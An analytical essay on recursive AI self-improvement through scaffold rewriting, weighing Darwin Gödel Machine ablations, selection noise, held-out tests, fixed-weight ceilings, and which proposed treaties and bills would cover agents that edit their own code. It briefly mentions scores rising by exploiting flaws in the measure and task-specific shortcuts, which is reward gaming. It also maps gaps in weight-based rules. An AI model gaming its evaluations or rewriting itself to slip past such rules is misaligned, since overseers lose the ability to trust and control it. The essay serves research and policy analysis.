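An agent's score can rise during a self-improvement run even if rewriting its own code contributes little. The search may have tried many scaffolds and kept the best, the seed agent may have been unusually easy to improve, the top scorer may have been lucky in its tests, or the new scaffold may use more computation on each task. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is useful for separating these explanations because its paper also reports results for versions with parts removed.

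### Removing self-modification and the archive

Zhang and colleagues tested three reduced versions. In the fixed-modifier version, the seed agent makes every change, so a better file editor helps later agents fix bugs but is never used to modify an agent. The no-archive version keeps only the latest agent that can still edit code and always modifies that one. The greedy version keeps the archive but always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

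| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

With a fixed modifier, the search still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. So about 60% of the gain did not require an agent that modifies itself. In this comparison, self-modification accounts for at most the remaining 40%.

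Removing the archive lowered scores far more, although those agents still rewrote themselves. The no-archive version also lost selection, because it continued from its latest working agent even when that agent scored worse than its parent. The greedy version is a fairer test of the archive because it does select by score. Its results suggest that selection accounts for most of the no-archive version's loss, and that building on some weaker agents added another 8 to 10 points.

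Zhang and colleagues give one score for each reduced version. They report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Those figures are consistent with individual scores of 38%, 42% and 42%, so the 38.0% in the table was probably not a lucky run. If the fixed-modifier version's scores vary as little, chance is an unlikely explanation for its 10-point deficit on Polyglot. The same check isn't possible on SWE-bench, where neither version has repeat runs.

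The full system's SWE-bench run also cost more, at about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the fixed-modifier and no-archive runs. Much of the difference probably comes from testing, because 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code and went on to the larger tests, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two. Zhang and colleagues take the higher share as a sign that self-improvement helps to produce better agents. The higher share also gave the full system more candidates from which to pick its best agent.

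### The seed's poor editor

Before the DGM existed, Anthropic published a score of 49% on SWE-bench Verified for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's scaffold was simple and hand-written, with a prompt, a tool for shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The DGM's seed had the same three parts and scored 20.0%.

Anthropic's score covers all 500 tasks and the DGM's covers only 200, but that difference probably does not explain the gap. OpenHands, the human-built agent in the DGM comparison, scored 53.0% on the full benchmark and 51.0% on those 200 tasks, so the smaller set was only slightly harder for it.

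The editor is a more likely explanation. Anthropic had tried several ways of editing files and found that replacing one passage with another was the most reliable. Its tool makes the replacement only if the passage appears exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error so the model can try again. The DGM's seed agent could only overwrite whole files. Agent 24, the turning point of the DGM's run, introduced an editor with the same exactly-once rule and scored 40.5%. By then the DGM had made about two thirds of its eventual gain, largely by adding a feature that engineers had already built for this model.

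Zhang and colleagues say they kept the seed simple on purpose, so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. That is reasonable for a demonstration, and the DGM did find the better editor without anyone asking for it. But the gain is 30 points only when compared with that simple seed, and about one point, well within the noise, when compared with the hand-written scaffold.

However, a weak starting point cannot explain every result. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE, their system that improves agents without task scores, on mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. After six accepted changes, the agent's score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. It also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot, each measured on 50 tasks. Because no scores guided the changes, ELITE could not have selected a version that scored well by chance.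 The samples are small, though. A gain of 6 points on 50 tasks is three tasks, and this was a single run.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The DGM's Polyglot run shows what happens when a system picks its best agent by a noisy score. The winner solved 19 of the 50 tasks, or 38.0%. If an agent's true success rate is p and the test has n tasks, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate) is

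SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The winning agent scored 38.0% on 50 tasks, with a standard error of about 7 points. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7%, roughly one standard error lower. The seed agent scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark. The apparent gain therefore shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5, almost entirely because the winner's score fell.

The seed's score hardly changed because nobody had chosen the seed for its score. An agent's score reflects both ability and luck, so picking the highest scorer favours lucky agents as well as able ones. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 30%. On a 50-task test, their scores will typically miss 30% by about 6.5 points, and the highest of the 20 scores will average about 42%. On a second test, the agent with that score would average about 30%. In a real run, the agents differ in ability and attempt the same tasks,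 so the inflation is usually smaller than in this example. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks.

Even the 16.5-point gain is slightly inflated, because the full benchmark of 225 tasks includes the 50 used for selection. If each agent solved as many of those 50 as it had during selection, the winner solved 50 of the other 175 and the seed solved 25. On that assumption, the score on tasks not used for selection still doubled, from 14.3% to 28.6%, a gain of about 14 points.

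Scores also vary by chance because the model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Standard deviations stayed above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, and the DGM ran its models at a temperature of 1.

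Repeated selection can also fit a system to the particular tasks in the test. *cua-speedrun* (2026) provides a clear example, although the system being improved was a forecasting method rather than an agent. A coding agent had to find a way of choosing 32 of 107 computer-use tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent tried 34 methods and received feedback based on six models. The prediction error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

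Searches for scaffolds have the same weakness. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate program-search system, with random sampling, which asks a model for many scaffolds independently and keeps the one with the best validation score. The scaffolds had to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both methods chose scaffolds whose accuracy dropped sharply on new problems, to below that of a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, they estimated a 49% chance that ShinkaEvolve's would beat the one from random sampling.

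*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, the Stanford study of the method behind ADAS, found something similar. On the tasks used for selection, designs that built on the best earlier agents averaged 60.3% across four benchmarks, and designs that ignored all earlier results averaged 60.0%. On held-out tasks, they averaged 55.2% and 55.9% respectively. Both beat the best hand-designed agent, which averaged 49.0%. In this setting, the search improved on hand-designed agents, but learning from earlier designs added no measurable gain.

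### Separate tasks for searching and testing

The usual remedy is to divide the tasks before the search begins. Darzi, Balija and He did this in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), using Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of short Python programming problems. Their method tries to predict how good a change to the scaffold will be before running it. They used 16 tasks to fit the prediction formula, another 48 or 64 (depending on the benchmark) to choose parents and the final winner, and the remaining 100 or 145 only for the final test. They gave every method the same number of test evaluations and ran each method 12 times.

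| Scaffold | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best of 96 early edits | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| Chosen by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Chosen with predicted scores | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

The best method gained between 4 and 8 points over the starting scaffold. With 12 runs, each average has a standard error of roughly one point, so luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain the gains. They are much smaller than the DGM's, but the starting scaffold also limited the model less, since it already ran the tests and retried once.

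The row for early edits gives a rough idea of how much a long chain of improvements adds. Those 96 edits are at most two steps from the starting scaffold, and the best of them achieved about a quarter to two thirds of the final gain. This range probably understates what a short search can do, because Darzi and colleagues chose the best early scaffold using only 16 tasks, but chose the others using 48 or 64.

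A second study with held-out tasks found no average gain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite its scaffold on 45 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after. They attribute the lack of gain to shortcuts that work only on particular tasks.

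That result is weaker evidence against self-improvement than it seems. The search lasted only five rounds, compared with the DGM's 80, and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. Wang and colleagues point out that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to help.

Keeping tasks separate does not solve every problem, because scores have sometimes risen when a system exploited a flaw in the measure itself.

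### Would more attempts have done as well?

The DGM's best agent makes up to three attempts per bug. To credit the scaffold with the DGM's gain, one would have to test the seed agent with the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

Wang and colleagues compared scaffold rewriting with repeated attempts on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, giving each method five rounds or five attempts. One attempt with the starting scaffold scored 68.2% on average. Five independent attempts, with the model choosing the best, scored 72.3%, while five rounds of rewriting scored 67.4%. When the methods could use the tasks' own tests, five attempts reached 82.0%. The rewritten scaffold scored 69.7% on one attempt and 79.0% on the best of five, so most of its improvement over the original 68.2% came from having several tries.

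This comparison leaves out one advantage of a rewritten scaffold. Someone who relies on five attempts has to make five on every new task, whereas a better scaffold would keep working with one. But the improvement has to carry over to new tasks, and in this study it did not.

Rewriting did much better on long games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games without instructions, and its score compares how many actions an agent and a person need. Wang and colleagues started from a strong hand-built scaffold and allowed 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its approach and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Memory alone accounted for 4.8 points of GPT-5.6 Terra's 17-point gain, and most of the rest came from new skills and tools, such as one that compares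 successive frames.

Both versions started with the same good scaffold and had the same budget, so a weak start or extra attempts can't easily explain those results. The same model played the game and rewrote the scaffold, so the ideas did not come from a stronger designer. But the agent adapted each scaffold to a single game while playing it, and the experiment did not test whether a scaffold from one game would help in another.

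### What a search costs and when it pays

Testing probably accounted for most of the cost of the DGM's two-week run on SWE-bench. A 60-task test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so agents that could still edit code would cost about $14,000, not counting the 200-task tests. On Polyglot, 60 tasks with o3-mini cost only $5. Zhang and colleagues note that better agents tend to cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

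*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* works out when such spending pays for itself. An automatically designed agent has a fixed design cost F, a cost c per question and an accuracy a. Over n questions, each correct answer costs

(F + n × c) / (n × a)

As the number of questions n grows, the design cost per question shrinks, and the total cost per correct answer approaches c / a, the cost of running the agent on one question divided by its accuracy. Suppose a hand-designed agent costs 1 cent per question and gets 60% right, or 1.67 cents per correct answer. A $15 search finds an agent that costs 1.1 cents per question and gets 72% right, so its total cost per correct answer approaches 1.53 cents. The search pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the new agent cost 1.3 cents per question, each correct answer would cost at least 1.81 cents, and no number of questions would recover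 the $15.

The researchers found a break-even point on only two of their four datasets, MMLU and DROP, at about 15,000 questions, and only when the designer ignored earlier designs. On MGSM and GPQA, the better accuracy never made up for the higher cost of running the agents.

This calculation leaves out the cost of building the hand-designed agents. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should include the salaries of the engineers who build leading coding agents, which could easily exceed $22,000. The calculation also does not account for cases where a correct answer is worth much more than the cost of computing it.

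Searches have also become much cheaper. When Ren and colleagues reran the DGM in 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a run took about 43 hours and cost about $45. It used 810 task evaluations, fewer than the original, but most of the saving must come from the cheaper model. Cost is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2025, but it is still unclear whether the gains carry over.

### How far transfer answers the objections

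Zhang and colleagues' main defence is that the gains transfer. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored twice as high as the seed agent on Polyglot, and they conclude that it acquired general skill instead of fitting itself to one benchmark.

Transfer is good evidence against the objection about selection, because luck on one set of tasks should not help on another. It is weaker evidence against the objection about the seed, because the starting agent had to rewrite whole files on both benchmarks, and replacing its editor could help on both no matter who replaced it. Transfer also doesn't show whether recursion contributed to the gain, since a scaffold that people wrote by hand could transfer equally well.

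The 2026 rerun produced less favourable results. Ren and colleagues used the DGM's seed and ran the system three times on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The average score rose by 26.7 points on those tasks, which also guided the search, but fell by 0.7 points on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 on 50 Polyglot tasks. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, a single run gained 16.7 points on the search tasks, 6.0 on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on Polyglot.

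The newer model may partly explain why so little transferred. The seed already scored 64% on both of the other benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its crude editor can't have hindered that model as much as it hindered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General improvement was still possible, though, because ELITE's agents started from the same seed and gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot.

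Choosing by score may have been part of the problem. In another run, Ren and colleagues changed ELITE so that it tested seven candidates on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the highest scorer. This version's final score on SWE-bench Pro was 91.7%, up from ELITE's usual average of 85.6%. On Polyglot it scored 62.0%, slightly below the seed and down from ELITE's usual 69.3%.

Other systems that select by score have transferred better. Liu and colleagues report that scaffolds their Mendel Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot remained useful, without further changes, on parts of SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Their system compares attempts at different tasks, which may steer it towards weaknesses that show up in several of them.

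## Does the fixed model set a ceiling?

The gains from scaffold rewriting often slow down. STOP's later rounds mostly refined ideas from earlier rounds, and the hyperagents' progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. This may be because a fixed model has a ceiling, a best result it cannot exceed with any scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, of the software company OnCorps, set out this argument formally in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*.

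### Why gains shrink under a ceiling

Suppose V measures the quality of an agent's work on a scale from 0 to 1, and round t of revision raises it by ηₜ. If no result can score above B, then all the gains together cannot exceed the room left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

Here V₀ is the starting quality. An agent that starts at 0.20 under a ceiling of 0.60 can gain at most 0.40, however many rounds it runs. If the first round gains 0.20 and each later round gains half as much as the one before, quality rises to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 and keeps approaching 0.60. A steady gain of 0.05 per round would reach the ceiling after eight rounds. Any fixed minimum gain per round would eventually take the agent past the ceiling, so the gains must shrink towards zero.

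The inequality does not determine when the slowdown comes. The same agent could gain 0.01 a round for 20 rounds and then 0.15 in one round, so a run of small gains does not prove that it is near its ceiling.

The argument also depends on the scale having a maximum. A benchmark scored in percent has a ceiling of 100% for every model, so scores have to level off even if the model itself has no limit. The proof does not apply to open-ended scales, such as the number of requests a program handles per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect progress to slow there too, but they have not proved it.

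### Two assumptions

The researchers connect the ceiling to the weights with two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can widen what an agent can reach while the weights stay the same. In their example, an agent is blocked by a test that fails at random. It writes a small script that isolates the test and keeps the script for later rounds, so it can check fixes it could not check before. The second is that the weights W set a final limit, V*(W), on the quality an agent can reach with any scaffold its model can construct.

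If the scaffold and the weights both limit performance, an agent with a fixed model will level off eventually, though perhaps not smoothly. Suppose its current scaffold can reach a score of 0.40 and its weights allow 0.60. Progress stalls near 0.40 until the agent writes a useful tool and jumps to 0.55 without any training. This is why the researchers want auditors to watch the scaffold as well as the weights.

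The researchers checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean cannot check whether the two assumptions fit real agents, and the researchers have not measured either one.

The first assumption has some mathematical support. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) consider a model that can only determine whether two points in a network are directly linked. A scaffold can use this model to find out whether any route connects one point to another. It queries the model about links from the starting point, then from each point it reaches, and keeps a list of the points it has visited. The paper proves that no model with a fixed number of layers and a practical size can answer all such route questions in one pass, even with a short chain of reasoning. The proof relies on a widely believed conjecture in complexity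 theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. A model with 1.7 billion weights solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems when a scaffold combined 85 calls to it. When they trained the same model to reproduce the scaffold's work in one pass, it levelled off near 36%. A model with four billion weights closed the gap. These results show that a scaffold can add to what a fixed model does alone, but not that an agent can keep improving what it can do by repeatedly rewriting its scaffold.

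The second assumption is harder to define precisely. Quality cannot exceed 1, so every model has some upper limit. The assumption matters only if that limit is well below 1 and only new weights can raise it.

Fixed weights may not limit what an agent can compute in principle. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a simple external memory that supplied the next prompt and stored the result of the last one. With a small, fixed set of prompts and no change to its weights, the model could simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract machine that can run any algorithm.

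Given enough memory and time, then, even a model from 2022 can carry out any computation. A practical ceiling must have some other cause, such as the model never finding the right program or the program taking too long to run. V*(W) is therefore a limit on what a model can discover, which is much harder to measure than what it can execute. So a person or a stronger model can raise an agent above its own ceiling by giving it a scaffold it could not have written.

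### Evidence of levelling off

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, try to fix 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite in up to four rounds each. Before each new round, the agent received no feedback, its previous patch, or its previous patch and a list of the tests that still failed. They ran every combination of model, bug and feedback type five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. The score for each bug was the share of its tests that passed.

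After the first attempt, Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. Haiku's fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and 0.033. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but the experiment's design could have produced it too. The agent stopped working on a bug once it had solved it, and solved bugs counted as zero gain in every later round. The bugs that remained were also the harder ones. In one group of 275 Sonnet attempts, the number that could still improve fell from 113 to 49. That would cut the average gain by more than half even if the remaining attempts gained as much as before.

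The agents in the experiment revised their patches while their tools and control code stayed the same, so the experiment did not involve scaffold rewriting either. At most, it illustrates how progress levels off under one fixed scaffold.

The researchers also asked whether more agents would raise the ceiling. They counted each combination of model, feedback and repeat as one agent, which gave 30 agents. A majority of the 30 failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, so a vote could not have solved those. The researchers also proved that picking the best agent's answer cannot raise the ceiling, but their proof concerns the highest quality reached on any task, not the average over many tasks. If one agent solves only the first half of a benchmark and another solves only the second half, each scores 50%, but picking the right answer for each task would score 100%.

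Their other evidence comes from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, each a series of commits (saved sets of changes). In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of changed code fell as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before. But 9,395 sessions of human programming from before AI tools existed show the same kind of decline, with each commit about 86% as large as the last. Programmers evidently make the big changes first and polish afterwards, which can explain the decline without any limit in a model's weights.

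### The proposed experiment

To find out whether scaffolds widen an agent's reach, the researchers propose an experiment that they did not run. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every scaffold would attempt the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success, so solved tasks could no longer distort the averages. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. Coverage is a rough measure of what an agent can solve at all.

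If the first assumption is right, coverage should level off under each of the first three scaffolds, but at a higher point when a new tool extends the agent's reach. Under the fourth scaffold, coverage could level off and then rise again within a single run. If coverage is the same under all four, the assumption is wrong for these scaffolds, and an auditor who checks only the weights would miss nothing.

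Even a clear result would not settle the second assumption. Rising coverage with each new scaffold would show that an agent's abilities can expand, but no finite series of scaffolds can rule out a better one.

### Did stalled systems reach a ceiling?

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, concluded that changing only the scaffold seems to have limits. Their system, SICA, ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used OpenAI's o3-mini for difficult reasoning. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The score fluctuated, with 47% in round 9 and 27% in round 13. A five-minute time limit kept the starting score low, so some of the early gain came from faster file editing.

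In a second experiment, SICA improved very little on AIME mathematics problems and GPQA. Robeyns and colleagues note that o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, an average of 83%, while the whole agent averaged 76%. In many runs, the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. The researchers suspect that some of the reasoning steps SICA added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

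SICA's stall is weak evidence that the weights set a ceiling, because its own model, o3-mini, could already do better. Sending each question straight to o3-mini, itself a very simple scaffold, scores seven points higher than SICA did.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which one fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both played text-based games and rewrote its scaffold. In the full version, the model could also rewrite its strategy for revising the scaffold. The table shows average progress through each game, with Gemini 3 Pro's leaderboard scores for comparison.

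| Game | Starting scaffold | Evolved, strategy fixed | Evolved, strategy editable | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% | 96.0% |
| Crafter | 11.6% | 36.4% | 44.6% | 57.3% |
| TextWorld | 40.0% | 46.0% | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| MiniHack | 0.8% | 5.8% | 15.8% | 40.0% |
| NetHack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.8% |

The largest gain usually came in the first of five rounds, which fits diminishing returns. But on TextWorld the search ended at 46.0% when its strategy was fixed and at 65.0% when the model could edit the strategy. The weights were the same in both runs, so 46.0% cannot have been the model's ceiling.

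On NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, rewriting the scaffold achieved almost nothing. Zhou attributes this both to the model's limited ability and to the lack of useful feedback. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because when nearly every version scores zero, the scores don't show which changes help.

### Adding weight changes

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) compared changing only the scaffold with changing both the scaffold and the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the scaffold around gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, until progress stalled. The system then trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

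| Task | Start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes | Scaffold's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| Speeding up a protein-modelling program (score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Filling gaps in gene-activity data (score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

Training helped on all three tasks after scaffold changes had stopped helping. The effect was largest on the protein-modelling program, which runs on a graphics chip. Scaffold changes brought its running time down to 12,483 microseconds, and training then cut it to 1,017. This is the best evidence here that fixed weights can limit an agent's performance.

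This still does not show where the ceiling is, because training gave the system many more attempts, and Hebbar and colleagues do not report a run that used the same budget for further scaffold changes. On the legal task, the training reward came from running the model's programs on the test cases, so the 70.1% is not a held-out result.

The gene-activity task shows how a search can stall early. After training, the model added a two-line step that rounds its estimates to whole numbers and removes negative ones, because a cell cannot contain a fractional or negative number of molecules. The scaffold search had never found this step. But the step could have been added to the scaffold without any training, so the fixed model could have done better than the 0.241 at which the search got stuck.

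### Calling or training another model

An agent that can switch models is limited by the best model it has access to, so its ceiling can rise whenever a company releases a better one. The Gödel Agent's scores, for example, jumped once it began calling GPT-4o.

An agent could also train a model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their ceiling does not hold for a scaffold that can change the weights. Their example is SEAL, in which a model writes the data for its own further training. SEAL has a different limit, since its performance on earlier tasks declines as updates accumulate.

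A run with a fixed language model may still involve some training. On SIA's legal task, most of the scaffold-only gain came after the designer model rebuilt the agent around a text classifier, a small statistical model that learns from labelled examples. The system trained this classifier to reach its score of 50.0%, while the weights of gpt-oss-120b did not change.

### Scaffold gains and model gains

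New models have recently raised bug-fixing scores more than better scaffolds have. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares published SWE-bench scores. With the same scaffold, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. With GPT-4o, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that difference comes from the change of model.

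Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also measured how much scores vary by chance. They tested seven models in three scaffolds that people use in practice, and reran some combinations unchanged. On 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every scaffold. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the older Claude Opus 5's score changed by at most one task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, had gained much from a better editor in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

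Some pairings of model and scaffold did affect scores. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode scaffold than in the other two, probably in part because OpenCode does not let the model continue when a long response gets cut off. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in the simplest scaffold.

A similar pattern appears in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks. Liu and Han report that scores span 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because a range tends to widen as more items are included.

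Other results show much larger scaffold effects. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran current models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30.2% in another called PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in PI, so the choice of scaffold decided which model looked better. Li and colleagues traced some failures to simple faults. For example, PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block a whole run.

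The gap can be just as wide between a specialised scaffold and a general one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 had the same 34-point gap, scoring 46% and 12%.

It is not clear that scaffolds matter less as models improve. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), Jason Starace tested this prediction on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points, and the most capable model benefited most on harder tasks. The narrow range among recent models on SWE-bench may therefore be due more to that benchmark having too few difficult tasks left than to scaffolds mattering less.

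An evolved scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In Zhou's experiment, evolved scaffolds raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average over the five games from 18.9% to 41.4%, close to Claude Opus 4.5's leaderboard average of 42.1% but well below Gemini 3 Pro's 52.1%. However, the scaffolds had evolved on the same games, which gave DeepSeek an advantage over the other models.

Replacing a poor scaffold can thus raise scores as much as a new generation of models does, while on ordinary bug fixing, switching between good scaffolds usually changes the score by a few points. But these comparisons cover only scaffolds that people or AI systems have already built. The best result is therefore a lower bound on what a fixed model can do, and the model's ceiling could be far higher.

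## What would a ban framed around weights catch and miss?

A ban that applies only when someone trains a model or changes its weights would miss STOP, Meta Agent Search, the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), because every change those systems kept was to the scaffold. But few proposals take that form. Of nine proposals from 2024 to 2026, three depend on how much computation went into training, and only one of them is a ban. None of the nine prohibits changing weights as such. The other six depend on self-improvement, AI that improves AI, or what a system can do, and several are broad enough to cover an agent that edits its own tools.

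### Rules triggered by training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, wrote its ban as an international treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

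- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight.
- From 10²² FLOP, governments must report a training run to a new international agency before it starts. The agency can monitor the run, pause it or refuse it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For post-training, which is further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its current draft gives the same numbers.

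One NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 990 trillion of these operations a second, so it would need about 117 days at full speed to reach 10²². Sixteen of them would take 73 days to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. Any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility under international monitoring.

The treaty defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradient-based or other methods of search or learning. Parameters are the weights and similar numbers inside a model. An agent that edits its own Python code doesn't change them, so none of its computation counts towards the limits.

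The treaty also restricts research into better methods of creating frontier models (the most capable models of their time), even when the experiments are small. But its definition of this research excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, and gives prompting as an example. Rewriting a scaffold seems to fall under the same exemption.

Two other provisions reach further. The first article bans developing artificial superintelligence "by any means", and the treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A scaffold that made an agent this capable would therefore be illegal, but this provision would not cover the many small edits that led to it. The same article bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but only as the treaty describes them, which refers back to its limits on training, chips and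 research. In an emergency, the head of the agency could also change what counts as restricted research, and so could bring scaffolds under the treaty. Such a change could last 30 days at a time unless the agency's council agrees to more.

The two American proposals that depend on training set a much higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and neither bans self-improvement. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, developers of systems above the threshold would have to take part in a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill defines superintelligence partly by a capacity to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could escape human control, but this definition only sets what the programme should look for.

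The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the most explicitly weight-based of the nine. It defines an AI model as a "set of parameter values or weights" produced by machine learning. Its transparency and independent audit rules apply to companies that have trained a frontier model. They would not apply to someone who rents such a model and lets an agent rewrite the scaffold around it, because that person has not trained one.

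The draft is less clear about the company that trained the model. Adding a new feature can count as a "substantial modification" if it makes it necessary to reassess the risk of a catastrophe. A powerful new scaffold could qualify, even though the model, as the draft defines it, would be unchanged.

### Rules triggered by self-improvement

In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on a list of red lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. One red line is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. The longer passage quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* covers both exact copies and new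 AI systems of similar or greater abilities, and does not mention weights or training.

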